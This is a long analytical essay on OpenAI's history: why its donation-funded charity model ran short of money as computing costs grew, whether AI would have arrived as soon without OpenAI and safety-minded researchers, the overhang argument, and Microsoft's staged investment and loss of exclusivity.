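Musk thought the $100 million in Brockman's draft announcement was hopelessly small, so OpenAI announced $1 billion, backed by his promise to cover any shortfall. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years.

The plan made sense if a shortage of ideas was the main obstacle to building AI. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing. Top people produce ideas, he wrote, and massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". Fifty leading researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, so $1 billion in actual funding would have paid them for twenty years. Pay accounted for 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2016, and Sutskever alone received $1.9 million.

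But OpenAI never received most of the pledged $1 billion. The non-profit raised $137 million in cash, according to a December post by OpenAI (2024), plus computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, Bloomberg reported. If the other donors gave about $99 million, his promise to cover the rest of the billion came to roughly $900 million, and he paid about 4% of it. He had set no deadline, and he left in 2018, so he could argue that the promise had lapsed.

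It still seemed that a supplier might give computing away for goodwill. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk an offer from Microsoft of $60 million of cloud computing over three years, in return for $10 million and OpenAI's help promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk replied that this made him "feel nauseous", and within four days Microsoft had dropped the demand for publicity.

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show donations then rising almost as fast as costs, but the 2018 total includes $20 million that a donor had pledged in 2017, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a note to the 2018 filing. The third column below counts that gift in 2017.

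| Year | Donations received | With the $20 million gift moved to 2017 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $53.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $29.9 million | $51.5 million |

New donations to OpenAI fell by more than 40% in 2018, while its spending rose by 80%. It had hoped to raise $100 million that year. Altman testified that after Musk suspended his quarterly donations, OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge Today's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

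### The hardware memo of July 2017

By then Sutskever had raised his estimate of the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk that the minimum was now 10 to 100 times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models, within two months.

A month later he set out what this meant for OpenAI as a business in a memo that OpenAI has since published. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that over the next year they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 to $6 million to run. The total was about 60% of everything OpenAI spent in 2017. By his estimates, OpenAI would still have been far behind Google Brain, which had about 100,000 GPUs, and Facebook's laboratory, which had 15,000 to 20,000.

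Sutskever expected the hardware bill to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". At the 2017 rate of giving, donors would have needed 300 years to supply $10B. He called funding the biggest part of the plan outside the team's direct control.

His total also depended on an early finish. He thought robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that AGI might follow within about eight. If annual spending at least doubles every year, each extra year more than doubles the total.

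In late August Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. She suggested that an initial $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. Less than two years earlier, the whole budget had been $1 billion.

Over the winter, OpenAI considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public but dropped the idea after its safety staff raised concerns and Musk refused to support it. In January 2018, Brockman reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

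In a March post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had begun to realise in early 2017 how much computing it would need, and that everyone understood this meant "billions of dollars per year". The released emails suggest that the annual figure came later. Sutskever's $10 billion was a total, and OpenAI recalled in its December post that its 2019 estimate was still about $10 billion in total. The phrase "billions per year" first appears in the emails in Musk's message of December 2018. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit when it wrote the March post, and an early date makes the for-profit talks of 2017 look more necessary.

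### What OpenAI spends now

Investors have since supplied sums that no donor had offered. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and $122 billion in a round that closed in spring 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). At that rate of spending, all the cash the non-profit ever raised would have lasted a day and a half, and the full billion would have lasted eleven days.

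This comparison is a little unfair to the founders, because much of the $34 billion went to serving customers, whom a pure research charity would not have had. But even if only a tenth of it paid for frontier research, that would be $3.4 billion a year, or 25 times all the donations the non-profit received in its lifetime.

OpenAI's expected costs are still growing. The company now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion. Its target for spending on computing rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute.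 July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Investors have also become warier. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is struggling to raise even that.

### Why the estimate moved

Sutskever explained the change in his June update. He thought 95% of progress came from running one big experiment quickly rather than many experiments at once. Until recently, a large cluster had helped only with running many at once.

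Suppose a university has 10 GPUs, Google has 1,000, and no experiment can use more than 10 at a time. Google can run a hundred experiments while the university runs one, but its experiments can't be any bigger. A university group that picks the right experiment can keep up. Then suppose engineers find a way to split one experiment across all 1,000 GPUs. Google can now finish in ten days an experiment that would take the university 1,000 days, or almost three years. To keep up, the university has to buy 990 more GPUs, even though the price of a GPU has not changed.

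Several groups worked out how to train one model across many GPUs at about the same time. Sutskever cited a Facebook paper that reported training an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. He also believed that AI breakthroughs had always come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of what they were doing if they wait longer. On that view, a laboratory can't make up for a small cluster by training for longer.

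He expected new chips to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Faster chips lower the cost of a given experiment but not the cost of staying at the frontier, because rivals buy the same chips and use them for bigger experiments. That cost depends on what the richest competitor is willing to spend, and OpenAI had chosen to compete with Google.

### Outspent, and by how much

The cost premise *failed*. It is also the best candidate so far for a *hindsight-only* failure, since the people who got it wrong knew the field well. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto started the deep learning boom with a model they trained on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. Three years later he had good reason to think that a small team could match a very large company. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (AM 870 The Answer, 2026) reported testimony from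 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that most people at the company still doubted OpenAI's claims before it invested in 2019.

Musk, however, saw in 2015 that OpenAI would be the poorer competitor. On launch day he told the new staff that rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Hassabis, by his later account, had already sold DeepMind because he expected funding to decide the race. Altman's comparison of the project to the Manhattan Project also hinted that it would be expensive. The wartime project cost about $25 billion in 2015 money, and a government paid for it.

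Forecasters had also published estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 100 trillion operations a second in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 10 quadrillion in 2005. These figures would have reassured a donor, because a good graphics card in 2015 cost about $1,000 and performed nearly 7 trillion operations a second. Reaching Moravec's estimate would have taken about 14 cards, or $14,000, and reaching Kurzweil's about $1.4 million.

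However, those estimates cover running a mind, not training one. Suppose that training takes as much computation as 30 years of human experience, and that researchers want the result in ten days. They would then need about 1,100 times as many cards, which would cost $16 million on Moravec's figure and $1.6 billion on Kurzweil's. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2015, and it would have shown that one experiment might cost more than the entire pledge or less than 2% of it. In his testimony, Sutskever gave a similar reason for needing a big computer, that "the brain is a big computer", which was also known in 2015.

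The founders foresaw that Google would outspend them, but they thought it would not matter much because talent would make up the difference. Nobody could fairly have expected them to foresee costs of tens of billions of dollars a year. Even with about ten more years of evidence and full access to its own accounts, OpenAI has just underestimated a single year's cash burn by nearly half.

But the non-profit ran short of money in 2018, when it was spending $51.5 million, about a twentieth of the sum its backers had announced, so it did not fail because it needed tens of billions. The founders could have found out how weak the pledge was in 2015 by asking each donor for a signed payment schedule. That part of the failure was *inferable*, because the budget depended on an open-ended promise by one man who was also running two other companies.

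Full payment of the pledged billion would have let OpenAI remain a charity for perhaps three more years. Its spending grew about 2.1-fold a year between 2016 and 2018, and at that rate the billion would have run out in early 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. After that, only the growth in computing costs would have mattered. The size of that growth was a *hindsight-only* matter in 2015, but no longer by July 2017, because Sutskever had put it in writing.

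OpenAI could also have chosen a cheaper mission. A charity can study AI safety or advise governments without training the largest models. The premise that the mission would be affordable failed for OpenAI, which insisted on staying at the frontier because its founders believed they would have no influence anywhere else.

### Pressure on control, structure and influence

The shortage of money weakened the other safeguards at the same time. While donors funded OpenAI, nobody had to decide who owned it. The dispute with Musk over votes began within weeks of the hardware memo. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld his donations during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs.

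OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure worked while the company needed a few billion dollars. By December 2024, OpenAI argued that to provide the larger sums it now needed, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and ten months later it had removed the caps.

Donors lost influence as OpenAI's budget grew. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, but would have been 0.03% of it in 2025. The new funders can ask for much more. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest in 2026 depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. That $35 billion is about 250 times what all the non-profit's donors gave in cash.

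## Expecting that it would have happened anyway

A laboratory that stays at the frontier also helps push it forward. People who worried about this often reassured themselves that someone else would do the same work if they did not. Altman's 2015 email began with a version of this thought, and Anthropic's founders repeated it in 2021. Unlike the rivals premise, this one is about what other laboratories would have done if the new one had never existed.

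### Eventually, as soon, and in the same way

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of three things:

- Somebody will build it eventually.
- Somebody will build it about as soon without us.
- Somebody will build it in about the same way without us.

Altman's email supports only the first claim, since he gave no date for AI's arrival. But his plan also depended on the second claim, because a laboratory that brings AI forward by decades leaves everyone decades less to prepare for it. It also depended on the third claim being false, because there was no reason to found OpenAI if its AI and Google's would have turned out alike.

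One can consistently accept the second claim and reject the third. For instance, the supply of chips might fix the date while the people in charge decide what kind of system to build. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first is not evidence for the second.

Suppose that building AI takes 60 units of work and that universities and existing companies do two units a year, so AI arrives in 30 years. Five new laboratories are considering joining, and each would add two units a year.

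| Laboratories that join | Years until AI | Years saved by the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each of five laboratories expects the other four to go ahead. It correctly calculates that AI will arrive in six years if the laboratory stays out and in five if it joins, and decides that one year hardly matters. So all five join, and AI arrives 25 years earlier than if none had. Their separate estimates add up to only five years, a fifth of their combined effect.

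The first laboratory to join a race to build general AI can't claim, as the fifth might, that the race would have happened anyway. In 2015, few well-funded laboratories apart from DeepMind were openly trying to build general AI, so OpenAI's position was closer to the first laboratory's than to the fifth's.

The second claim can still be true. Suppose chips will not be good enough for another 12 years, whatever anyone does. Two new laboratories would finish their work in 10 years and have to wait, so a third, fourth and fifth would change nothing. But the claim requires a limit on progress that the laboratories can't loosen.

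Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, calls this reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone considers an outcome so inevitable that contributing to it seems harmless, and so becomes one of its main causes.

### Safety researchers and the language model

Ngo (2026) applies this criticism to his own field in *What just happened?*, arguing that people who joined the leading laboratories to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more capable.

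In November 2016, Paul Christiano published a post on what he called "prosaic" general AI. He thought people might build such AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers should therefore study how to align systems like the ones they already had. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes the post as a foundational text for a field that was becoming more experimental.

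At OpenAI, Christiano and others worked on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. The researchers saw this as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

Dario Amodei argued that such research needed stronger language models. Alec Radford and Sutskever had done most of the work on GPT-1, but Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 GPUs. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo believes that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and that Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported it.

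By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him explaining that it was a safety project because a model that can look things up may be more honest. Several safety researchers joined him. Someone who was around the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and ChatGPT seems to have inherited much of WebGPT's code.

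Irving had moved to DeepMind. Its senior researchers had paid little attention to GPT-2, and the few who thought seriously about general AI mostly expected it to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds. Irving argued for language models, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Hassabis later said he had thought RLHF wouldn't work because it seemed too easy.

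Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that the company was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

Much of this is one participant's memory, and Ngo is very critical of the field he describes. He also withdrew one charge against Amodei, over the publication of OpenAI's paper on *scaling laws* (regularities in how models improve with size), after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Ngo complains that the field set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and did roughly the opposite, but he does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

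A researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic could say that another laboratory would build a chatbot if theirs did not, and would have been right. But the people at the other laboratories were often former colleagues who could say the same. Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had all worked on an influential 2017 paper on RLHF. In 2022 the three laboratories each published work on a language assistant that used it. This would be good evidence that the idea was about to appear whatever any one of them did if the groups had been strangers, but it is much weaker evidence because they were so closely connected.

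People outside the safety field did a lot of the work too. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and by 2021 the company had a chatbot that it had not released to the public. Without the safety researchers, the technology might have appeared at nearly the same time, but the popular product and the rush of investment might have come later.

### Speeding up now to slow down later

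Some people went further and argued that faster progress now could make AI safer by using up an *overhang*. An overhang is a stock of resources, such as chips or money, that developers could use to advance AI but are not yet using. If they start using it all at once, AI may improve suddenly. Using it up early would make progress faster now but slower later.

Christiano applied this idea to investment in agents, RLHF and training budgets. He wrote that exceptionally low investment in language model agents creates "dry tinder", because companies will rush to make all the easy improvements once the incentives grow. He argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then abruptly correct their mistake. He also thought it would be significantly better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending can grow faster from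 a low level.

Altman used the argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He thought it would be safest for general AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He also thought an early arrival made slow improvement more likely, because the AI would have less unused computing power to draw on.

According to this argument, starting early brings dangerous AI sooner but leaves more time between the first nearly dangerous systems and the ones that could take over. Suppose this period begins when a training run uses 100 units of computing power and ends when one uses 1,000. If laboratories start early, they reach 100 units in 2026 using every chip they can get. After that, they can only double their computing power each year, as factories make more chips, so the period lasts 3.3 years. If they start late, they reach 100 units in 2032, when the world has plenty of chips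 made for other purposes, so the period lasts one year.

The early start gives up six years of preparation before the dangerous stage and gains 2.3 years within it. That is a good trade if a year in the dangerous stage is worth more than about 2.6 years before it. It could easily be, because researchers would have real systems to experiment on and governments would have something concrete to react to. One commenter defends the overhang argument on this ground and says Ngo responded to a different argument.

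Ngo objects that each supporter of this argument picks an input to speed up and assumes that something else will hold progress back. He calls this assumed limit a "bottleneck of the gaps", meaning whatever no safety advocate has yet found a reason to work on. One person might defend better algorithms because money is limited, and another might defend more investment because chips are scarce. Others have worked on getting US visas for AI researchers. If all these efforts succeed, no bottleneck will be left.

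Excitement about AI has loosened the limit on chips, which was supposed to be the hardest one to change. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If an early start attracts enough money for the supply of chips to quadruple each year, the dangerous stage in the example lasts only 1.7 years. Each extra year in that stage would then have to be worth about nine earlier years.

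The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production, a year after he had given the lack of spare computing power as a reason to move quickly. Ngo had heard Altman make this overhang argument in person, and the chip plans convinced him that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but the plans undercut the argument either way.

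Ngo adds that many safety researchers now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without needing more chips, in which case hardware would not slow it down much. Defenders of the overhang argument reply that even this process would be slower with fewer chips in the world. Another commenter thinks this rapid self-improvement is now likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip spending, and that using up the overhang early was therefore badly timed. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, disagrees with Ngo about a lot but calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

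The reasoning is valid, but whether it favours speed depends on how strongly the supply of chips responds to excitement about AI. Altman's essay didn't estimate this, and Christiano's comparison of $1 billion with $10 billion doesn't settle it.

### Whether another path was better

Christiano also defends RLHF by arguing that it had little effect on the pace of AI. In a January 2023 retrospective, he wrote that safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI and were not trying to accelerate it, so they probably contributed little to its progress. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that by the time RLHF mattered more, somebody else would almost certainly have adopted it. He has also written that ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had simply trained it on good dialogues.

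Ngo finds this hard to believe. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ngo treats the larger model as one trained on example answers, but the headline comparison in OpenAI's paper was with the original GPT-3, so it is weaker evidence against Christiano's alternative than Ngo suggests. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, notes that the training had fitted the small model to its judges' tastes. Ngo concedes that this could greatly reduce the apparent advantage.

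His other example is the early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which by his account had no RLHF and gave some fairly unhinged answers. A chatbot like that would still have impressed people, but probably fewer would have wanted to use it every day. RLHF may therefore have mattered more for ChatGPT's popularity than for its underlying ability, and that popularity brought in the money.

Several commenters argue that a worse laboratory would otherwise have led the field. They say that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would still have made progress, perhaps more slowly, and no head of a leading laboratory would have been warning about the danger. Marks points out that today's models could be worse, since they mostly do not cause the havoc they are capable of and much of their reasoning appears in text that people can read. Ngo agrees that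 many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck.

One commenter calls the case for speeding up AI to make it safer "accounting fraud", because its supporters take credit for their good effects and treat the bad ones as inevitable. The charge is too harsh as a general rule, since a person can change how something happens without changing when. But it is fair to demand the same standard of evidence for claims about the good effects and the bad ones.

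The defence also depends on which laboratory would have led. In 2015 the leader would probably have been DeepMind, whose founders had already asked Google for an ethics and safety board, so OpenAI's founders could not simply assume that the alternative was careless. By 2021 the leader was OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had stronger reasons to expect it to be less careful because they had worked there. But Amodei had led much of the scaling that put OpenAI ahead, and Ngo accuses Anthropic of ignoring Amodei's part in creating the problem it now offers to solve.

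Other commenters doubt that a better route existed. Making AI more capable may have been easier than making it safe, and any warning about its power was likely to attract some people who wanted that power. Holding back can also hurt the group that does it. A commenter from a research group in Prague recalls that in early 2023 its members discussed several ways to get more out of language models and deliberately wrote none of them up. The group got almost no credit for this, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

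Ngo said he had moved a bit towards thinking that early work on RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time" rather than a mistake, after a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to summarise text. Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had anticipated and measured how the method would break down under pressure, so he was not endorsing the building of chatbots.

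### How much sooner?

Guesses at the total speed-up vary a lot. One commenter on Ngo's post gives two to four years as an upper bound on the effect of the AI safety community. A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant had earlier estimated six months to three years for the effect of people working at OpenAI alone.

Guesses like these imply a view about how much of the work those people did. About seven years passed between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT. If safety-minded people did a share *s* of the work that led to it, and nobody had replaced them, everyone else would have needed

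7 / (1 − *s*) years.

If the share were 10%, ChatGPT would have come nine months later, compared with three years later at 30% and seven years later at 50%. The range of six months to four years corresponds to shares of about 7% to 36%. Christiano's account suggests a share near the bottom of that range, and Ngo's a share near the top or above it.

The formula also leaves out two large effects. Other researchers would have taken over some of the missing work, which shortens the delay. But some of them were working on language models only because OpenAI had shown how well the models performed, which lengthens the delay.

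The gap between one team's success and the next team's gives some indication of how much later the work would have happened without the first team. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and companies in China and South Korea announced models of similar size about a year later. They knew from GPT-3 that such a model was worth building, and would probably have taken longer without that example, so a year is closer to a minimum for the delay than to a best guess.

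Ideas that somebody kept quiet are a better test of whether something would have happened anyway, because the next person had nothing to copy. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common. Janus did not publicise it widely, and other people found it anyway. A researcher who had urged the open-source group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same idea now says it is unclear whether this made any difference. The expectation that someone else will do it seems about right for an idea that anyone with access to a model can try in an afternoon.

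The assumption that it would have happened anyway is much less safe for a training run on 10,000 GPUs, which few companies could afford and even fewer wanted to attempt. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 falls in between. ChatGPT came out later that year, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the arrival of a popular chatbot by months at most. But ChatGPT came from OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders had worked, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened if neither group had built language models.

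Growth in AI spending before ChatGPT doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI and DeepMind, because both were already part of that trend. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history without OpenAI, in which the first very large language models appear inside cloud companies as dull but profitable infrastructure. Nobody calls them general, and nobody yet talks about making them larger and larger. This is plausible, but so is a history in which Google or some start-up releases a popular chatbot in 2023. Such stories are useful for questioning the claim that AI would have developed in the same way, but they can't establish how likely each alternative was.

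### Grading the three claims

The premise that somebody would eventually build powerful AI looks safe. Companies in several countries were training very capable models by 2026, and it is hard to believe that none of them would ever have started. The claim that they would have built it in the same way was probably false, at least in the short run, since Irving's arrival seems to have changed what DeepMind worked on. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders hoped to change how AI developed, so their arguments did not depend on that claim.

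They did need the claim about timing, which is *undecided*. The evidence does not rule out a speed-up of six months, which would leave most of their reasoning intact, or one of four years, which would badly damage it. The claim is most plausible for a single late entrant, such as Anthropic, and least plausible for all the safety-minded people at the three laboratories combined, because they did too much of the important work for their absence to have made no difference.

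If the timing claim did fail for the group, the failure was *inferable*. The philosopher Derek Parfit had described the underlying mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book well known in the circles that many safety researchers came from. He argued that people judge an act by its own small effect and ignore the large effect of the set of acts it belongs to. A researcher joining OpenAI could have asked what would happen if everyone with the same worries and reasoning also joined, which is close to what Ngo now recommends. The size of the effect would have been much harder to predict, because ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI.

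## Whether reasoning from one argument was at fault

Each of the five decisions, from DeepMind's sale to Anthropic's founding, rested mainly on one short argument, and in each case at least one hidden premise failed or is still in doubt. This is weak evidence that reasoning from one argument was at fault, because the five are not a random sample. Failed bets of this kind make unusually good stories, since one can point to the premise that failed.

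Suppose 100 organisations each make a large decision because of one argument, another 100 do so for a mixture of reasons, and 60 decisions in each group fail. Writers describe 30 of the failures in the first group but only six in the second, because those have no single mistake to explain. A reader who counts the published failures will conclude that single-argument bets fail five times as often, even though both groups failed at the same rate. A fair comparison would count the successes and failures of each method, but nobody has done this for AI. Without that count, it helps to look at a single-argument bet that succeeded and a large decision that people made for many ordinary reasons.

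### A wager on computing power

OpenAI's most successful bet also rested on one argument, that larger models trained with more computing power would keep getting more capable without any new theory of intelligence. Around 2018 Dario Amodei made the case in a long, unpublished document about what he called the "big blob of compute". Jan Leike made a similar case to DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and expected general AI in about six years. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, recalls in *What just happened?* that Shane Legg was almost the only other person there who agreed.

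A cluster thinker would probably have sided with the majority. DeepMind had one of the best records in the field, and its senior scientists thought progress would come from better algorithms. In his essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky also recommends "regression to normality", which means that the stranger an argument's implications are, the more robust its support has to be. The idea that a few dozen people could approach human-level intelligence mainly by buying more chips was very strange.

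OpenAI went ahead, and the models improved much as the argument implied. GPT-2 was about 13 times the size of GPT-1, and GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws found that a tenfold increase in computing power cut a language model's prediction error by about 11%, and that the pattern held over a very wide range of sizes. But according to Ngo, Amodei and Leike both expected general AI to have arrived by now, so they were wrong about the timing.

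Luck may partly explain why the scaling bet turned out differently from the founding of OpenAI, but the scaling bet could also be tested cheaply. If a $1 million training run can show whether a $100 million run is likely to work, a laboratory that gives the idea a 30% chance can risk $1 million to find out. OpenAI did roughly this with each new GPT. The control premise could not be tested on a small scale. A board that could easily dismiss the head of a fifty-person charity would learn very little from that about whether it could dismiss him once the company was worth billions.

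The success of the scaling bet was also part of the reason donations could no longer pay for the mission, so acting on a correct argument about scaling undermined the argument for a non-profit, which assumed that they could.

### Microsoft's many reasons

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had doubts before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. When OpenAI pitched its commercial plans in early 2018, it had recently moved its computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to Google's. Scott worried that the talks would be "a big distraction", according to GeekWire's report of his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He also asked colleagues by email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. Later that year, over dinner with Altman, he learned that Reid Hoffman, the donor he had in mind, was investing in OpenAI's new company.

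In June 2019 Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. They gave several reasons:

- Google had pulled ahead by using its own training infrastructure, and Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results.
- Microsoft lacked experience and talent, so building its own programme would be slow and risky.
- Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what it had to build.

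These reasons could fail separately. If OpenAI's models had disappointed, Microsoft would still have learned how to build AI supercomputers. The two companies finished their first one within six months, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

Three of the plan's own premises mattered most. Microsoft expected exclusivity, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider". Microsoft also expected access to OpenAI's technology, although a clause in the contract could end its access to later models if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. And Microsoft assumed that it could rely on another company for its core technology without becoming captive to that company.

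Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw the danger in the last of these. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so whatever it gave OpenAI came out of its own researchers' share. He described the result as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

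Over the following years Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026) published the terms of the last two.

| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's only cloud provider. |
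| January 2025 | OpenAI may buy computing power elsewhere, but Microsoft has the right of first refusal. |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal. It holds about 27% of the company and keeps rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence stops being exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whether or not it reaches AGI. |

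Amazon put pressure on the remaining exclusivity when it said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's cloud and chips. Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to press reports summarised by Quartz (2026), but Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, notes that Microsoft never took legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the clause about AGI was unchanged, but two months later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from the new wording that it no longer applied.

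So exclusivity failed and access held, but the dependence is harder to judge. In June 2026 Microsoft presented its own frontier models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) treats as a move away from relying on OpenAI. But Microsoft now depends on OpenAI as a customer, even though OpenAI spends far more than it earns. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026 and still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

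Microsoft has still done very well. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and by October 2025 its stake was worth about $135 billion on paper. But a Microsoft executive testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, had passed $100 billion. Microsoft can, however, use much of that equipment for other customers.

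Having several reasons helped, because losing exclusivity did not destroy the value of the shares or of what Microsoft had learned. But Microsoft also benefited from investing in stages. Quartz (2026) gives the sums as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, so Microsoft committed less than 8% of the money before it had seen GPT-3. It also kept its influence by continuing to supply something that OpenAI needed. At one point it had provided 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company and had effective approval rights over major transactions. During the crisis of November 2023, Nadella objected to two possible directors, and OpenAI later appointed someone else he had suggested.

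Microsoft was judging the deal by its benefit to Microsoft, which is a much easier test to pass than making AI safer for everybody. Having many reasons doesn't guarantee a good result either. In 2013 Microsoft published a whole presentation of reasons for buying Nokia's phone business, and within two years it wrote off more than the purchase price.

### Several arguments with one premise

Karnofsky should have been the person least likely to rely on a single argument, because he had written the standard defence of cluster thinking three years before he made the grant to OpenAI. The public case for the grant looks like a cluster, since Open Philanthropy listed several benefits. However, most of them depended on Open Philanthropy keeping its influence over OpenAI, or at least a close relationship with it.

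| Benefit that Open Philanthropy expected | What would remain if the relationship ended after three years |
|---|---|
| More safety research inside OpenAI | Work already finished, and any habits that survived |
| A part in policy discussions once transformative AI looked close | Almost nothing, unless that happened within three years |
| The ability to react to many possible futures | Almost nothing |
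| Ties with leading researchers, and between OpenAI and groups worried about AI risk | Personal friendships, if the researchers stayed |
| More legitimacy and better careers for safety researchers elsewhere | Some of it, for as long as OpenAI still looked careful |
| A better understanding of AI research | Most of it, though such knowledge dates quickly |
| Whatever good OpenAI did with the money | All of it |

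The last two rows are fairly independent of the others. But Open Philanthropy did not base its argument on the money, and a better understanding of AI research would have been worth much less than $30 million.

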